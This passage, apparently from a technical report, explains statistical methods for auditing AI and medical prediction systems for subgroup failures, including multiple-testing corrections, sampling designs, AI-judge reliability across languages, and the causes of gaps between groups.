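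The auditor has to restrict which groups count. Kearns and colleagues note that if groups can be defined after the fact, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. They therefore allow only groups defined by a fairly simple rule on the attributes. Their measure also multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, so a 50-point gap in 2% of the population counts the same as a 2-point gap in half of it. This protects against noise but gives little weight to severe failures in small groups.

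*Multicalibration* is a related idea for models that predict probabilities. A model is calibrated if about 20% of the people it assigns a 20% risk go on to have the event. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) requires this to hold within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of young men, 30% of young women, 30% of older men and 10% of older women, and the four groups are equally large. A model that gives everyone a 20% risk is calibrated for men, women, the young and the old, but it understates young women's risk by 10 points. To correct the model, a program looks for a group in which the average outcome differs from the prediction, shifts the predictions for that group by the difference, and repeats this until no noticeable gap remains, which takes four corrections in this example.

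Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a program can achieve multicalibration for any collection of large groups without making the model much more complicated. The guarantee doesn't extend to small groups, such as the patients of one clinic. A multicalibrated model can also fail to rank people within a group, for example by giving every young woman a risk of 30%.

### Two hundred tests and ten false alarms

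An auditor who tests 200 groups at the 5% significance level should expect about ten false positives even if the system works equally well for everyone. If she publishes only those ten, they will look like strong evidence of failure.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 groups, each group is tested at the 0.025% level instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. This makes real failures harder to detect. Suppose the normal error rate is 10% and each group has 100 labels. A group then needs 16 errors to be significantly worse at the 5% level, but 23 at the corrected level. If its true error rate is 20%, its chance of being flagged falls from 87% to 26%.

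A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups the auditor flags. If she flags 20 groups at the 5% level, about one should be a false alarm. The procedure is reasonable when an alarm only leads to a closer look, but less so when it could lead a hospital to withdraw a product.

Alternatively, the auditor can search one half of the labels for the worst groups and test those groups on the other half. If she shortlists five, she has to correct for only five tests instead of 200. The group with a 20% error rate then needs at least 11 errors in 50 cases to be detected, which has a 42% chance of happening. But the group must first make the shortlist, and about five of the other 199 groups will have ten or more errors in the first half by chance. It has only about a one in two chance of being shortlisted, so its overall chance of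 detection is a little over one in five, slightly worse than with the Bonferroni correction.

A held-out sample also gives a fair estimate of the size of the gap, whereas the estimate used to shortlist a group is usually exaggerated. It works even when nobody can say how many groups the search considered, as with clustering. But it can't show whether a failure is peculiar to one dataset, because both halves come from the same source. To check that, the auditor needs new cases from a later period or another site. Enough new cases also make up for the statistical power lost by splitting the data.

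*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a free toolbox that automates much of this for medical images. The user supplies a table of predictions, correct answers and patient characteristics, and sets a minimum group size and a maximum number of characteristics to combine. Comparing every pair among 200 groups would take 19,900 tests, so the toolbox compares each group with only one other. It applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which is slightly less strict than the plain Bonferroni correction but gives the same protection against false positives.

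The toolbox can miss a disparity because it compares a group with people who differ from it in both characteristics, such as women under 25 with men of 25 and over. In the example by Kearns and colleagues, it would compare Black men with white women and report no difference, because the classifier accepts everyone in both groups. Comparing Black men with everyone else would show acceptance rates of 100% and 33%.

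In one of Sutariya and Petersen's case studies, a chest X-ray model's specificity for "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but its AUC did not, so a search that used only AUC would have missed this difference. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the shared threshold led to different trade-offs between missed disease and false alarms.

### Can anyone act on a discovered group?

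One objection to automatic discovery is that its groups may mean nothing to the people in them or to those who have to fix the problem. Nobody thinks of themselves as a member of group A6, so its members can't complain on its behalf, and a hospital can't tell its staff to take special care with them. Even the groups from the unfairness tree, which have exact descriptions, usually combine three or more characteristics and don't match any community.

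Bissoto and colleagues reply that a hospital can act on a group without understanding it. Software can assign each new image to a group and send those from a failing group to a specialist. Developers can also keep the group as a hard test for later versions of the model. If an expert finds out what the images have in common, better remedies become available. For example, the hospital can take another image if the view of the heart is distorted, and developers can retrain the model if it relies on pacemakers. The researchers tried retraining with group A10 as a stand-in for patients with pacemakers. Balanced accuracy on 200 images with pacemaker annotations rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but with so few images the gain could be due to chance.

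A plausible but inaccurate description of a group may do more harm than no description. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors could manually check patients like those in group A0, men with a high body mass index, because the model found only 10% of the enlarged hearts in that group. But its sensitivity was 47% among all severely obese patients, the same as for everyone, and 48% among all men. Sensitivity could still be lower for patients with both characteristics, but the paper gives no figure for them. Similarly, sensitivity was 17% in a group described as older patients but 45% among all patients over 60. These characteristics are common in the groups but may not be why the model fails. A hospital that followed the descriptions might check thousands of patients for whom the model works normally and miss some of those for whom it fails. Before acting on a description, an auditor should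 measure the error rate among everyone who fits it.

Automatic discovery also can't replace checking the groups that people already care about. In the same study, the model's specificity was 89% for Black patients and 94% overall, so healthy Black patients received false alarms more often. None of the 15 discovered groups was significantly associated with being Black, so an auditor who looked only at those groups would have missed the difference.

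## Which sampling designs expose local failures, and what do they cost?

An auditor needs graded cases from each group, whether she plans the groups in advance or discovers them in the data. Grading costs money, so most evaluations grade only a sample. The *sampling design* is the rule for choosing which cases to grade, and it determines how many come from each group. With 10,000 graded cases, a design that yields a usable figure for every language can give a less precise overall score than one that yields almost no information about a small language.

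### How many labels does a group need?

If a group has error rate $p$ and the auditor grades $n$ of its cases at random, the 95% margin of error is $m = 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for the number of labels gives

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2} .$$

Estimating a 10% error rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 139 labels, and estimating it to within 2 points takes about 865. The size of the group hardly matters unless the labels cover a large part of it. A language with a hundred thousand conversations needs almost as many labels as one with ten million, so a 2-point margin in each of twenty languages takes about 17,300 labels.

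Comparing two groups takes more labels, because both estimates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

labels. The number rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

| Error rates in the two groups | Labels needed per group |
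|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | about 20 |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 6% and 5% | about 8,100 |

Severe failures therefore take few cases to detect, provided the sample includes the group. Measuring sensitivity takes more, because only positive cases count toward it. If 5% of a group's patients have the disease, an auditor has to draw about 2,780 patients from the group at random to get 139 positives.

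### Dividing 10,000 labels

In *simple random sampling*, every case has the same chance of selection. A group with 1% of the traffic gets about 100 of 10,000 labels, which gives a margin of error of 5.9 points if its error rate is 10%. The auditor doesn't have to know the groups beforehand and can regroup the labels later in any way. But the number of labels each group gets is random, and a group with 0.01% of the traffic has a 37% chance of getting none.

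*Stratified sampling* removes this element of luck. The auditor sorts the cases into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number $n_g$ at random from each. In *proportional* allocation, $n_g = n\,w_g$, where $w_g$ is the group's share of the traffic, so the group with 1% gets exactly 100 labels, which is still very few.

Suppose she uses *oversampling*, giving that group 1,000 labels instead and the other 99% of the traffic 9,000. The small group's margin falls from 5.9 points to 1.9. With a single small group, the majority's estimate loses little precision. Its variance rises by a tenth, which widens its margin from 0.59 points to 0.62.

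Oversampling distorts the unweighted average of the labels, so the auditor has to weight each group's result by its real share, $\hat E = \sum_g w_g \hat e_g$. If the system fails on 50% of the small group's cases and 10% of the rest, its true overall error rate is 10.4%, but the unweighted average of the 10,000 labels would be about 14%.

With more small groups the trade-off gets harder. Take an assistant that receives 90% of its requests in English and 1% in each of ten other languages. It fails on 10% of requests in every language except one, where it fails on 50%. The auditor could use *equal* allocation, which gives each of the $K$ groups $n/K$ labels, or *Neyman* allocation, which gives group $g$

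$$n_g = n\,\frac{w_g S_g}{\sum_h w_h S_h}$$

labels. Here $S_g$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes in the group, which for right-or-wrong labels is $\sqrt{p_g(1-p_g)}$. She could also choose a compromise, such as 5,000 labels for English and 500 for each other language. The margins, in percentage points, would be:

| Allocation | Labels: English / typical small language / failing language | English | Typical small language | Failing language | Overall |
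|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 9,000 / 100 / 100 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 0.59 |
| Neyman | 8,940 / 99 / 166 | 0.6 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 0.59 |
| Compromise | 5,000 / 500 / 500 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 0.75 |
| Equal | 909 / 909 / 909 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Neyman allocation is optimal for estimating the overall figure but poor at finding local failures. In the example, it gives the failing language only 66 more labels than proportional allocation does, because $S_g$ is 0.3 at a 10% error rate and can never exceed 0.5. If the assistant failed on every request in that language, $S_g$ would be zero and the formula would assign the language no labels. An auditor could calculate the total without more labels from that language only if she already knew that outcomes there never varied.

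Equal allocation suits comparisons between languages, but it makes the overall margin of error three times as wide. The compromise gives the small languages most of the benefit and keeps the overall figure precise enough for nearly any use.

### Neyman allocation in practice

As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, an auditor can't apply the Neyman rule exactly because she learns how much the outcomes vary only by grading them. She can instead use another model's guess at that variation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's uncertainty to sort benchmark questions into strata and allocate labels for testing a larger model. On average, this reduced the squared error of the overall score by 16% relative to simple random sampling, while equal or proportional allocation over the same strata reduced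 it by about 9%. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), allocation guided by automatic scores reduced squared error by 3% with one AI judge and 7% with another on the same preference data, but it could do harm in other settings.

The alternative is a *pilot*, a small first round of labels from which the auditor estimates each $S_g$. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show how this can go wrong. Apart from a constant, the variance of the overall estimate is proportional to the sum of $N_g^2 S_g^2/n_g$ over the groups, where $N_g$ is the number of cases in the group. One more label in group $g$ reduces this by

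$$\frac{N_g^2 S_g^2}{n_g(n_g+1)},$$

and always placing the next label where the reduction is largest produces the best possible allocation. But with ten pilot labels, a group with a 5% error rate shows no errors 60% of the time. Its estimated $S_g$ is then zero, and the rule never goes back to it. In their tests with small pilots, simple rules based on such estimates could do worse by more than a factor of ten.

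Their remedy is to draw $S_g$ at random from the values that are plausible given the labels so far. A group with few labels then sometimes draws a high value and receives another label. On a collection of online comments, this lowered squared error by 7% to 14% compared with equal allocation. That gain is again in the overall average, though, and shows little about any one group.

When labels differ in price, the rule makes the number of labels in a group proportional to $N_g S_g/\sqrt{c_g}$, where $c_g$ is the price of one label. If a Swahili label costs four times as much as an English one, the auditor buys half as many Swahili labels as she would if the prices were equal. This makes the overall score cheaper to estimate, but it widens the margin of error for Swahili, which depends on the number of Swahili labels.

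### Cheap sorting before expensive grading

Stratified sampling requires knowing each case's group, which many products don't record. For example, a chat log has no field for dialect. In *two-phase sampling*, the auditor collects some cheap information about a large random sample, uses it to sort the cases, and pays for labels on only some of them.

Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of an assistant's conversations. The auditor draws 100,000 conversations, runs a dialect detector on all of them, and has people grade 865 of the roughly 1,000 that it marks, plus 2,000 of the others. To get 865 conversations in the dialect without the detector, people would have had to grade about 86,500. The overall error estimate is

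$$\hat E = \sum_g \frac{n'_g}{n'}\,\hat e_g ,$$

where $n'$ is the size of the first sample and $n'_g$ the number of its cases that the detector puts in group $g$.

The weak point of this design is the dialect detector. If it misses half of the conversations in the dialect, 500 of them end up in the group where people grade only about one in fifty. About ten graded conversations would then represent half of the dialect. Those ten might also be the most important, since text that confuses a dialect detector may confuse the assistant too. An auditor who ignored them would report an error rate for only the half of the dialect that is easier for software to process.

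Pinterest evaluates product changes with a two-phase method because labeling content for every version and every segment of users would be too slow and expensive to do by default (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026, *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*). The company labels a random sample, uses it to estimate how often content with a given risk score breaks the rules, and applies those rates to much larger logs. This works for a segment if the scores mean the same thing there as elsewhere. If a score of 0.2 corresponds to far more violations in one language than in the others, rates estimated from all languages together will hide the difference.

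### Searching for the worst group

An auditor who mainly wants to know whether any group fares badly can use early results to choose which groups to examine further. For example, she could grade 30 cases from each of 100 groups, which takes 3,000 labels, and follow up on every group with nine or more errors. A group with a 50% error rate has a 99% chance of being followed up, while a group with a 10% error rate has a chance of about 0.2%. The screening would catch a group with a 20% error rate only about one time in eight.

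Many practitioners search much less formally, picking 10 to 50 cases as they go. Ordinary significance tests don't work for this, because someone who checks the p-value after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually find a "failure" in any system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that remains valid however the auditor chooses the next group and whenever she stops.

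The test works like a series of bets. Suppose every group is supposed to have a success rate of at least 90%, and the auditor bets that the groups she picks have only 60%. After each case, she multiplies her stake by the probability of the outcome under her bet, divided by its probability at the target rate. A failure multiplies it by $0.4/0.1 = 4$, and a success by $0.6/0.9 = 2/3$. If the true success rate is 90%, the average multiplier is

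$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1 ,$$

so no strategy can make money on average. The chance that her stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most one in 20. If it does, she can conclude at the 5% level that some group falls short. In a group where half of the cases fail, this can happen quickly. Three failures and two successes already multiply the stake by 28.

In the experiments, such tests sometimes reached a conclusion after 20 cases. But because the auditor deliberately looks for difficult cases, her labels can't show how well the system does on average, or even in one group. If she finds no group that misses the target, one may still exist. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing the audit rules out failure in sufficiently large groups only if the search is certain to find any failing group eventually, and even then only as the number of cases grows without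 limit. If she does find a failing group, she still needs a fresh random sample from it to measure how bad the problem is.

### When complaints decide what gets a label

Companies often have people review conversations that users complained about or that software flagged. This costs little and finds many failures. But nobody knows how likely a given conversation was to be reviewed, so the reviewed conversations are not a probability sample.

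Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of treating such labels as random. They drew samples from their collection of rated chatbot answers, making answers people had rejected about twice as likely to appear as those people had picked. These samples underestimated satisfaction. As the samples grew, the error persisted and the share of 95% intervals containing the true value fell sharply. Correcting with an automatic grader's guesses, as in prediction-powered inference, would not have fixed the error, because the labeled cases are also a biased sample of the grader's mistakes.

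A rough calculation shows that more labels made the intervals worse by narrowing them without removing the bias. The sampling rule implies a bias of nearly 4 points on the 100-point scale. With a tenth of the ratings, the typical sampling error for a group was about 2.5 points, so an interval would contain the true value roughly two-thirds of the time. With a fifth of the ratings, the sampling error falls to 1.7 points, and the interval contains the true value only about 40% of the time.

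This was also a mild case of selection bias. The correlation between an answer's rating and its chance of selection was only about 0.03, and the resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online survey panel of volunteers. Complaints are likely to be a far more selective sample.

Complaint rates can even make the group with fewer failures look worse. Complaints per request equal the failure rate times the share of failures that users report. Suppose an assistant fails on 40% of Swahili requests and 5% of English ones, but Swahili speakers report 1% of their failures and English speakers report 10%. The company then receives four complaints per thousand Swahili requests and five per thousand English requests. English looks slightly worse, although the assistant fails eight times as often in Swahili.

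A company can learn from complaints what kinds of failure exist, but it can't determine how common they are from complaints alone, because it has no information about the people who didn't complain. It can estimate this by also grading a small random sample from each language.

### Daily random samples at Pinterest

Random sampling can work at large scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule. The system had run daily for more than a year. Its estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which supports the argument against relying on complaints.

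Violations are rare, so a simple random sample would contain very few. The system therefore samples items in proportion to their number of views multiplied by a risk score from another model. A small constant added to the score keeps every viewed item's chance above zero. To undo the oversampling, the estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by its probability of selection $p_j$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j C_j Y_j/p_j}{\sum_j C_j/p_j},$$

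where $C_j$ is the item's number of views and $Y_j$ is 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

For three kinds of violation, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the company could typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate. Too much emphasis on risky items can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation that weighted items by the fourth power of the risk score, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

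Every breakdown uses the same sample. For each sampled item, the system stores how many views came from each country and each part of the site, so an analyst can calculate a country's rate without labeling more items. The rate can still be imprecise for a small country, because if a country has 0.1% of the views, a daily sample of 10,000 includes only about ten of them.

The risk score can also make the estimate for a small group worse. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in a simulation, the overall estimate stayed correct on average, but its interval became 63% wider. If the score were poor in only one language, violations in that language would seldom enter the sample, and each one that did would carry a very large weight. The language's estimated violation rate would be close to zero on most days and jump on a few, and an analyst might dismiss those jumps as noise.

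### When an audit finds nothing

An audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the groups were too small. *KAISEN* tested when each explanation applies, using artificial patient data covering 16 diseases and 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance. The researchers generated the data, so they knew which disparities they had put in.

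They measured the gap between two groups as the difference in sensitivity or in false-alarm rate, whichever was larger. For each characteristic they also calculated the smallest gap that the test could reliably detect,

$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{n_+}} ,$$

where $n_+$ is the number of positive cases in the smallest group. Some of the results, with gaps in percentage points:

| Characteristic | Average gap | Positives in smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
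|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighborhood deprivation | 54 | 7 | 67 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The audit found no significant disparity by age or sex. The result for sex is probably right, since the researchers had put in no disparity, but the result for age is little evidence that no gap exists, because the audit could easily have missed one of 30 points. Race had a larger gap than food security but was significant for fewer diseases, because its smallest group had so few positives.

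The detectable gap is only a rough guide. The gap for neighborhood deprivation was below the detectable size and still significant for every disease, probably because the formula is based on only the smallest group. Even so, the ratio of each gap to its detectable size predicted significance better than the gap alone, with a rank correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.56.

It is harder to notice when an audit examines the wrong features. One part of the audit tests whether a disparity comes from the model's reliance on certain features or from bad labels. When given the right features, it was correct in all 144 test cases. The researchers then gave it unrelated features in 48 cases where the model was at fault. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12. Nothing in the results showed that these answers were wrong, and including more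 patients would not have corrected them.

A continuous audit can also be too slow. The researchers made the model gradually miss more disease among patients with public insurance or none, and checked the gap after every 1,200 patients. At the middle alarm setting, the monitor detected 40 of 48 such changes, after an average of about 3,000 patients. A stricter setting gave fewer false alarms but missed more changes and took longer. Nearly all the missed changes came from one of the three simulated populations and all the false alarms from another, so an alarm level that works at one hospital may not work at another. The simulations tested the audit method and don't show how large such gaps are among real patients.

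### What labels cost

When questions have known answers, a program can grade the responses, and the main expense is running the model. Kawano and colleagues cite $9,337 in usage fees for running one model through HELM, a large set of benchmarks, but that figure dates from 2022 and is a poor guide to current prices. Open-ended answers also need a judge, which can be almost free if it is an AI. In Kawano and colleagues' test on chatbot ratings, each of the AI judge's guesses cost less than a hundredth of a cent. At Pinterest, AI labels cost about 95% less than human ones, and the company could measure daily instead of monthly or quarterly.

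If a human grader takes five minutes per answer, 139 labels take about 12 hours and 865 take 72. Getting a margin of 2 points in each of 40 languages, with 865 labels per language, would take nearly 2,900 hours. In the governments' safety tests in ten languages, graders faced up to 6,990 answers per model. Before grading starts in a new language, an evaluator also has to find and train people who speak it, and translate and adapt the prompts. The work is the same for a language with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million, so evaluators are constantly tempted to leave small languages out or let an AI judge grade them.

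AI judges tend to be least reliable in these languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used AI judges in several languages or in languages with little data. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but often not in the languages where it mattered. One judge built for five languages was checked against people only in English. Eight papers made no such check, and three of those graded answers in languages with little data.

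The survey also describes evidence that judges are less accurate in some languages than in others. In one study, judges' verdicts were only weakly consistent across 25 languages, with an average agreement of about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest in languages with little data. In another study, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the people disagreed among themselves, especially in languages with little data and those that don't use the Latin alphabet. The models in these studies are no longer current, so the size of the problem may have changed, but evaluators still have to check their judge in each language they report.

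A judge that is more lenient in one language than another can hide most of a real gap in error rates. Suppose an assistant fails on 15% of English requests and 25% of Swahili ones, and the judge passes 10% of the bad English answers and 40% of the bad Swahili answers but never fails a good one. The measured error rates would be 13.5% and 15%, a gap of 1.5 points instead of 10.

If the evaluator knows the judge's mistakes, she can correct for them. Write $r$ for the share of bad answers that the judge catches and $f$ for the share of good answers that it wrongly fails. The true error rate is then

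$$E = \frac{E_{\text{judge}} - f}{r - f} .$$

But she needs $r$ and $f$ for Swahili, and only Swahili speakers can provide them. To estimate the judge's catch rate in Swahili within 10 points, they would have to find about 92 bad answers, which means grading about 370 answers. Those 370 labels alone would give the assistant's error rate within 4.4 points. So an AI judge saves little money the first time an evaluator measures a language, though it can save a lot if she repeats the measurement often and the judge's accuracy stays the same.

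For rare failures, false alarms are the bigger danger. If one item in a thousand breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags one acceptable item in a thousand, about half of the items it flags are acceptable. A larger sample would only measure the inflated rate more precisely. Dobi and colleagues therefore send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers and use the results to estimate the judge's error rates. Their study also found large differences between judges. For one kind of violation, the weakest model caught a share of true violations 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer did, while the strongest caught a share 4 points higher.

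Sampling can also burden graders and intrude on people's privacy. Human graders may have to read private conversations or disturbing material. Sorting cases by ethnicity or health requires collecting information that people may not want to give, and a published result for a group of six patients can reveal something about each of them. Pinterest's system samples content instead of users and limits how long it keeps the data, but an auditor of a medical system can't avoid using patient records.

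Time can be the tightest limit. If a clinic uses a system on 100 patients a day and 1% of them belong to a certain group, it takes more than four months to collect 139 cases from that group and well over two years to collect 865. No sampling design can speed this up, because the cases don't exist yet. The clinic can pool its results with those of other clinics, at the risk of hiding a failure that occurs only at its own site, or it can test the system on older records.

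### Matching the design to the question

| Design | Purpose | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | overall score, and groups that nobody has defined yet | lowest planning cost, many labels | small groups get few labels or none |
| Proportional strata | overall score with a guaranteed minimum for known groups | requires each case's group | small groups still get few labels |
| Equal numbers per group | comparing groups, finding the worst one | a much less precise overall score | failures inside a group or across several |
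| Neyman | the most precise overall score | a pilot or good guesses about variability | small groups, and groups where the system always fails |
| Oversampling with weights | usable figures for small groups and overall | slightly less precision for the majority | groups that the auditor didn't choose to oversample |
| Two-phase | groups or failures that are rare and unrecorded | a large, cheap first sample and a sorting tool | cases that the tool sorts wrongly |
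| Adaptive search | proving that some group falls short | few labels, close attention to results | how common failures are, and groups the search never reached |
| Complaints and flags | learning what kinds of failure exist | very low | people who don't or can't complain |

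## Does a gap between groups show that the system is at fault?

Suppose an audit finds that a diagnostic system is right for 84% of patients in group A and 72% in group B, and that chance cannot explain the difference. It is tempting to conclude that the system fails group B. But that follows only if the labels are equally reliable in both groups, the tested patients are typical of their groups, and the two groups' cases are equally difficult. Otherwise the gap may have another source, which calls for another remedy:

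| Source of the gap | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A worse model for the group | too few of the group's scans in the training data | more training data from the group |
| Harder cases | many patients with several illnesses | better scans or extra tests |
| Different base rates | the disease is five times as common in one group | a metric that doesn't depend on how common the disease is |
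| Selective inclusion | the data cover only patients who reached a specialist | data on the missing patients |
| Wrong labels | doctors test one group less often | checking the labels |

### Harder cases and different base rates

Suppose the system is right on 90% of easy scans and 60% of hard ones, in both groups. In group A 80% of the scans are easy, and in group B only 40% are. The accuracies are then

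$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 60 = 84\%, \qquad 0.4 \times 90 + 0.6 \times 60 = 72\%.$$

The whole 12-point gap comes from the mix of cases. If group A had B's mix, its accuracy would also be 72%.

A gap between groups can remain even when no better model is possible. Suppose an easy scan shows that the patient has either a 10% or a 90% chance of disease, a hard scan shows a 40% or 60% chance, and the system estimates these chances exactly. It predicts disease whenever the chance is above half, so it is right 90% of the time on easy scans and 60% on hard ones. No other system could be more accurate with the same scans.

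Now suppose the system is right on only 50% of group B's hard scans. B's accuracy falls to 66% and the gap grows to 18 points. A would still score 72% on B's mix of cases, so 6 points of the gap remain after adjustment. On A's mix, B would score 82% against A's 84%, a gap of 2 points. The weakness counts three times as much under B's mix because B has three times the share of hard scans. An auditor who wants to know how much accuracy B's patients lose because of this weakness should use B's mix.

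Different base rates can produce gaps in either direction. Suppose a system finds 80% of the sick and correctly clears 95% of the healthy in both groups, but half of the first group is sick and only a tenth of the second. Its accuracy is 87.5% in the first group and 93.5% in the second, while its precision is 94% and 64%. The system therefore looks worse for the sicker group by accuracy and for the healthier group by precision. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that directly comparing accuracy between samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful. They propose weighting sick and healthy patients to a common base rate and adjusting the model's scores to fit it, which works if the disease looks the same in both groups.

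### Causal diagrams and reweighting

Which adjustment is right depends on how the groups differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues use causal diagrams to sort out the possibilities. A diagram has arrows between the features that a model uses and the outcome it predicts. In some problems the features affect the outcome, as smoking affects the risk of cancer. In others the outcome affects the features, as a disease causes symptoms. For each direction there are two simple ways for groups to differ:

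| Pattern | Direction | What differs between the groups | What to match to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | features affect outcome | the mix of features | features |
| Outcome shift | features affect outcome | the risk for people with the same features | predicted risk |
| Label shift | outcome affects features | how common the outcome is | outcome |
| Presentation shift | outcome affects features | the features of people with the same outcome | predicted risk |

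In all of these patterns, even the best possible model can perform better on average for one group than for another. Matching on the outcome, as listed in the last column, works only if the model doesn't use group membership. Matching on predicted risk, which two rows of that column list, works only if the model uses group membership and is the best possible one.

To match the cases, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble one group. Write $m_i$ for the score on case $i$, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $v_i$ for the characteristic to match, and $\bar m_g$ for group $g$'s ordinary average. The remaining gap is

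$$T_g = \bar m_g - \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = P(\text{group } g \mid v_i).$$

In the scan example with equally large groups, easy scans get a weight of 1/3 and hard scans get 3/4, because those are the shares that come from group B. When the system is equally accurate in both groups on each kind of scan, the weighted average is 72%, the same as B's own accuracy, and $T_g$ is zero. The weights can't exceed 1, so a few cases with enormous weights can't make the estimate unstable.

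The statistic detects a remaining gap better than it measures the gap's size, because the reweighted population includes the group itself. When the system is right on only 50% of B's hard scans, $T_g$ is −1.5 points, although the system does 6 points worse on B than it would on A with the same mix of scans.

A more serious weakness is that a badly trained model can pass this test. Suppose the developers trained the system mostly on easy scans, and it is right on 50% of hard scans in both groups when better training could have reached 60%. Matching on difficulty explains the whole gap, because the system is equally bad at hard scans in both groups. But the poor training lowers accuracy by 6 points in group B and only 2 in group A, because group B has more hard scans. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend using the adjusted results alongside an ordinary breakdown by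 group.

They also tried the method on Californian census records, using one model to predict who earned over $50,000 and another to predict who had public health insurance. Differences in features explained much more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for the income model than for the insurance model. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with the same recorded features had different chances of having public insurance. Nobody knows the true causal diagram for these data, so the results can rule out some explanations but can't establish one. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a related tool that searches for groups in which a model's performance has dropped sharply and tests whether changes in features or outcomes could explain the drop.

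### People missing from the data

All of these adjustments assume that the data represent the people the system will serve. This assumption can fail because of how cases are chosen for labeling, as the previous section described, or because of how people come to be in the records.

In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, the data include 50% of the people with the outcome in the first group and 25% in the second, along with 80% of the people without it in each group. If one person from each group has a true risk of 50%, a model that fits the data perfectly predicts a risk of 38% for the person in the first group and 24% for the person in the second. Both predictions are correct among the people in the data, so an auditor who checks whether outcomes match predicted risks in each group finds nothing wrong. An ordinary breakdown by group also misses the problem because it describes only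 the people in the data.

If inclusion in the data depends only on recorded features or group membership, the best model that uses both still estimates everyone's risk correctly. If inclusion depends on the outcome, the estimates are wrong, and if it depends on both the outcome and the group, they can be wrong by different amounts in each group. The auditor then needs outside information about how people entered the data.

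### Missing and wrong labels

Undertesting in medicine can make a model look less precise for one group of patients even when it works equally well for both. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick, and in each group the model flags 80 of the sick and 90 of the healthy. Doctors test everyone in A, but in B they fail to test a random half of the sick, whom the records then count as healthy. As a result, 40 of the 80 correct flags in B are counted as false alarms, and measured precision is 47% in A but 24% in B.

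Missing tests can also hide a gap. Suppose the model flags only 50 of the 100 sick patients in group B. Doctors test 60 of the 100, mostly those with obvious symptoms, whom the model also tends to flag. If it flags 48 of those 60, its measured sensitivity is 80%, the same as in group A.

Developers often train models on the same incomplete labels, which can make the model itself worse for one group. But Chang and colleagues showed that if the groups have the same features and risks, undertesting one of them creates no gap in how well the model ranks patients. In simulations where one group was at higher risk, undertesting that group widened the gap. Undertesting the lower-risk group left the gap in AUC at 0.01 or less, even when nearly all of that group's sick patients went untested.

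Testing rates do differ between groups in practice. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency visits by Black and White patients at two American teaching hospitals. At the Boston hospital, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. After the researchers matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, the difference shrank from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. For troponin, a test for heart damage, matching reversed the difference, with Black patients tested more often by 2.1 points. An auditor therefore can't assume that one group is undertested on every test. These figures don't show who needed the tests, so some of the difference could be unnecessary testing of the group tested more often.

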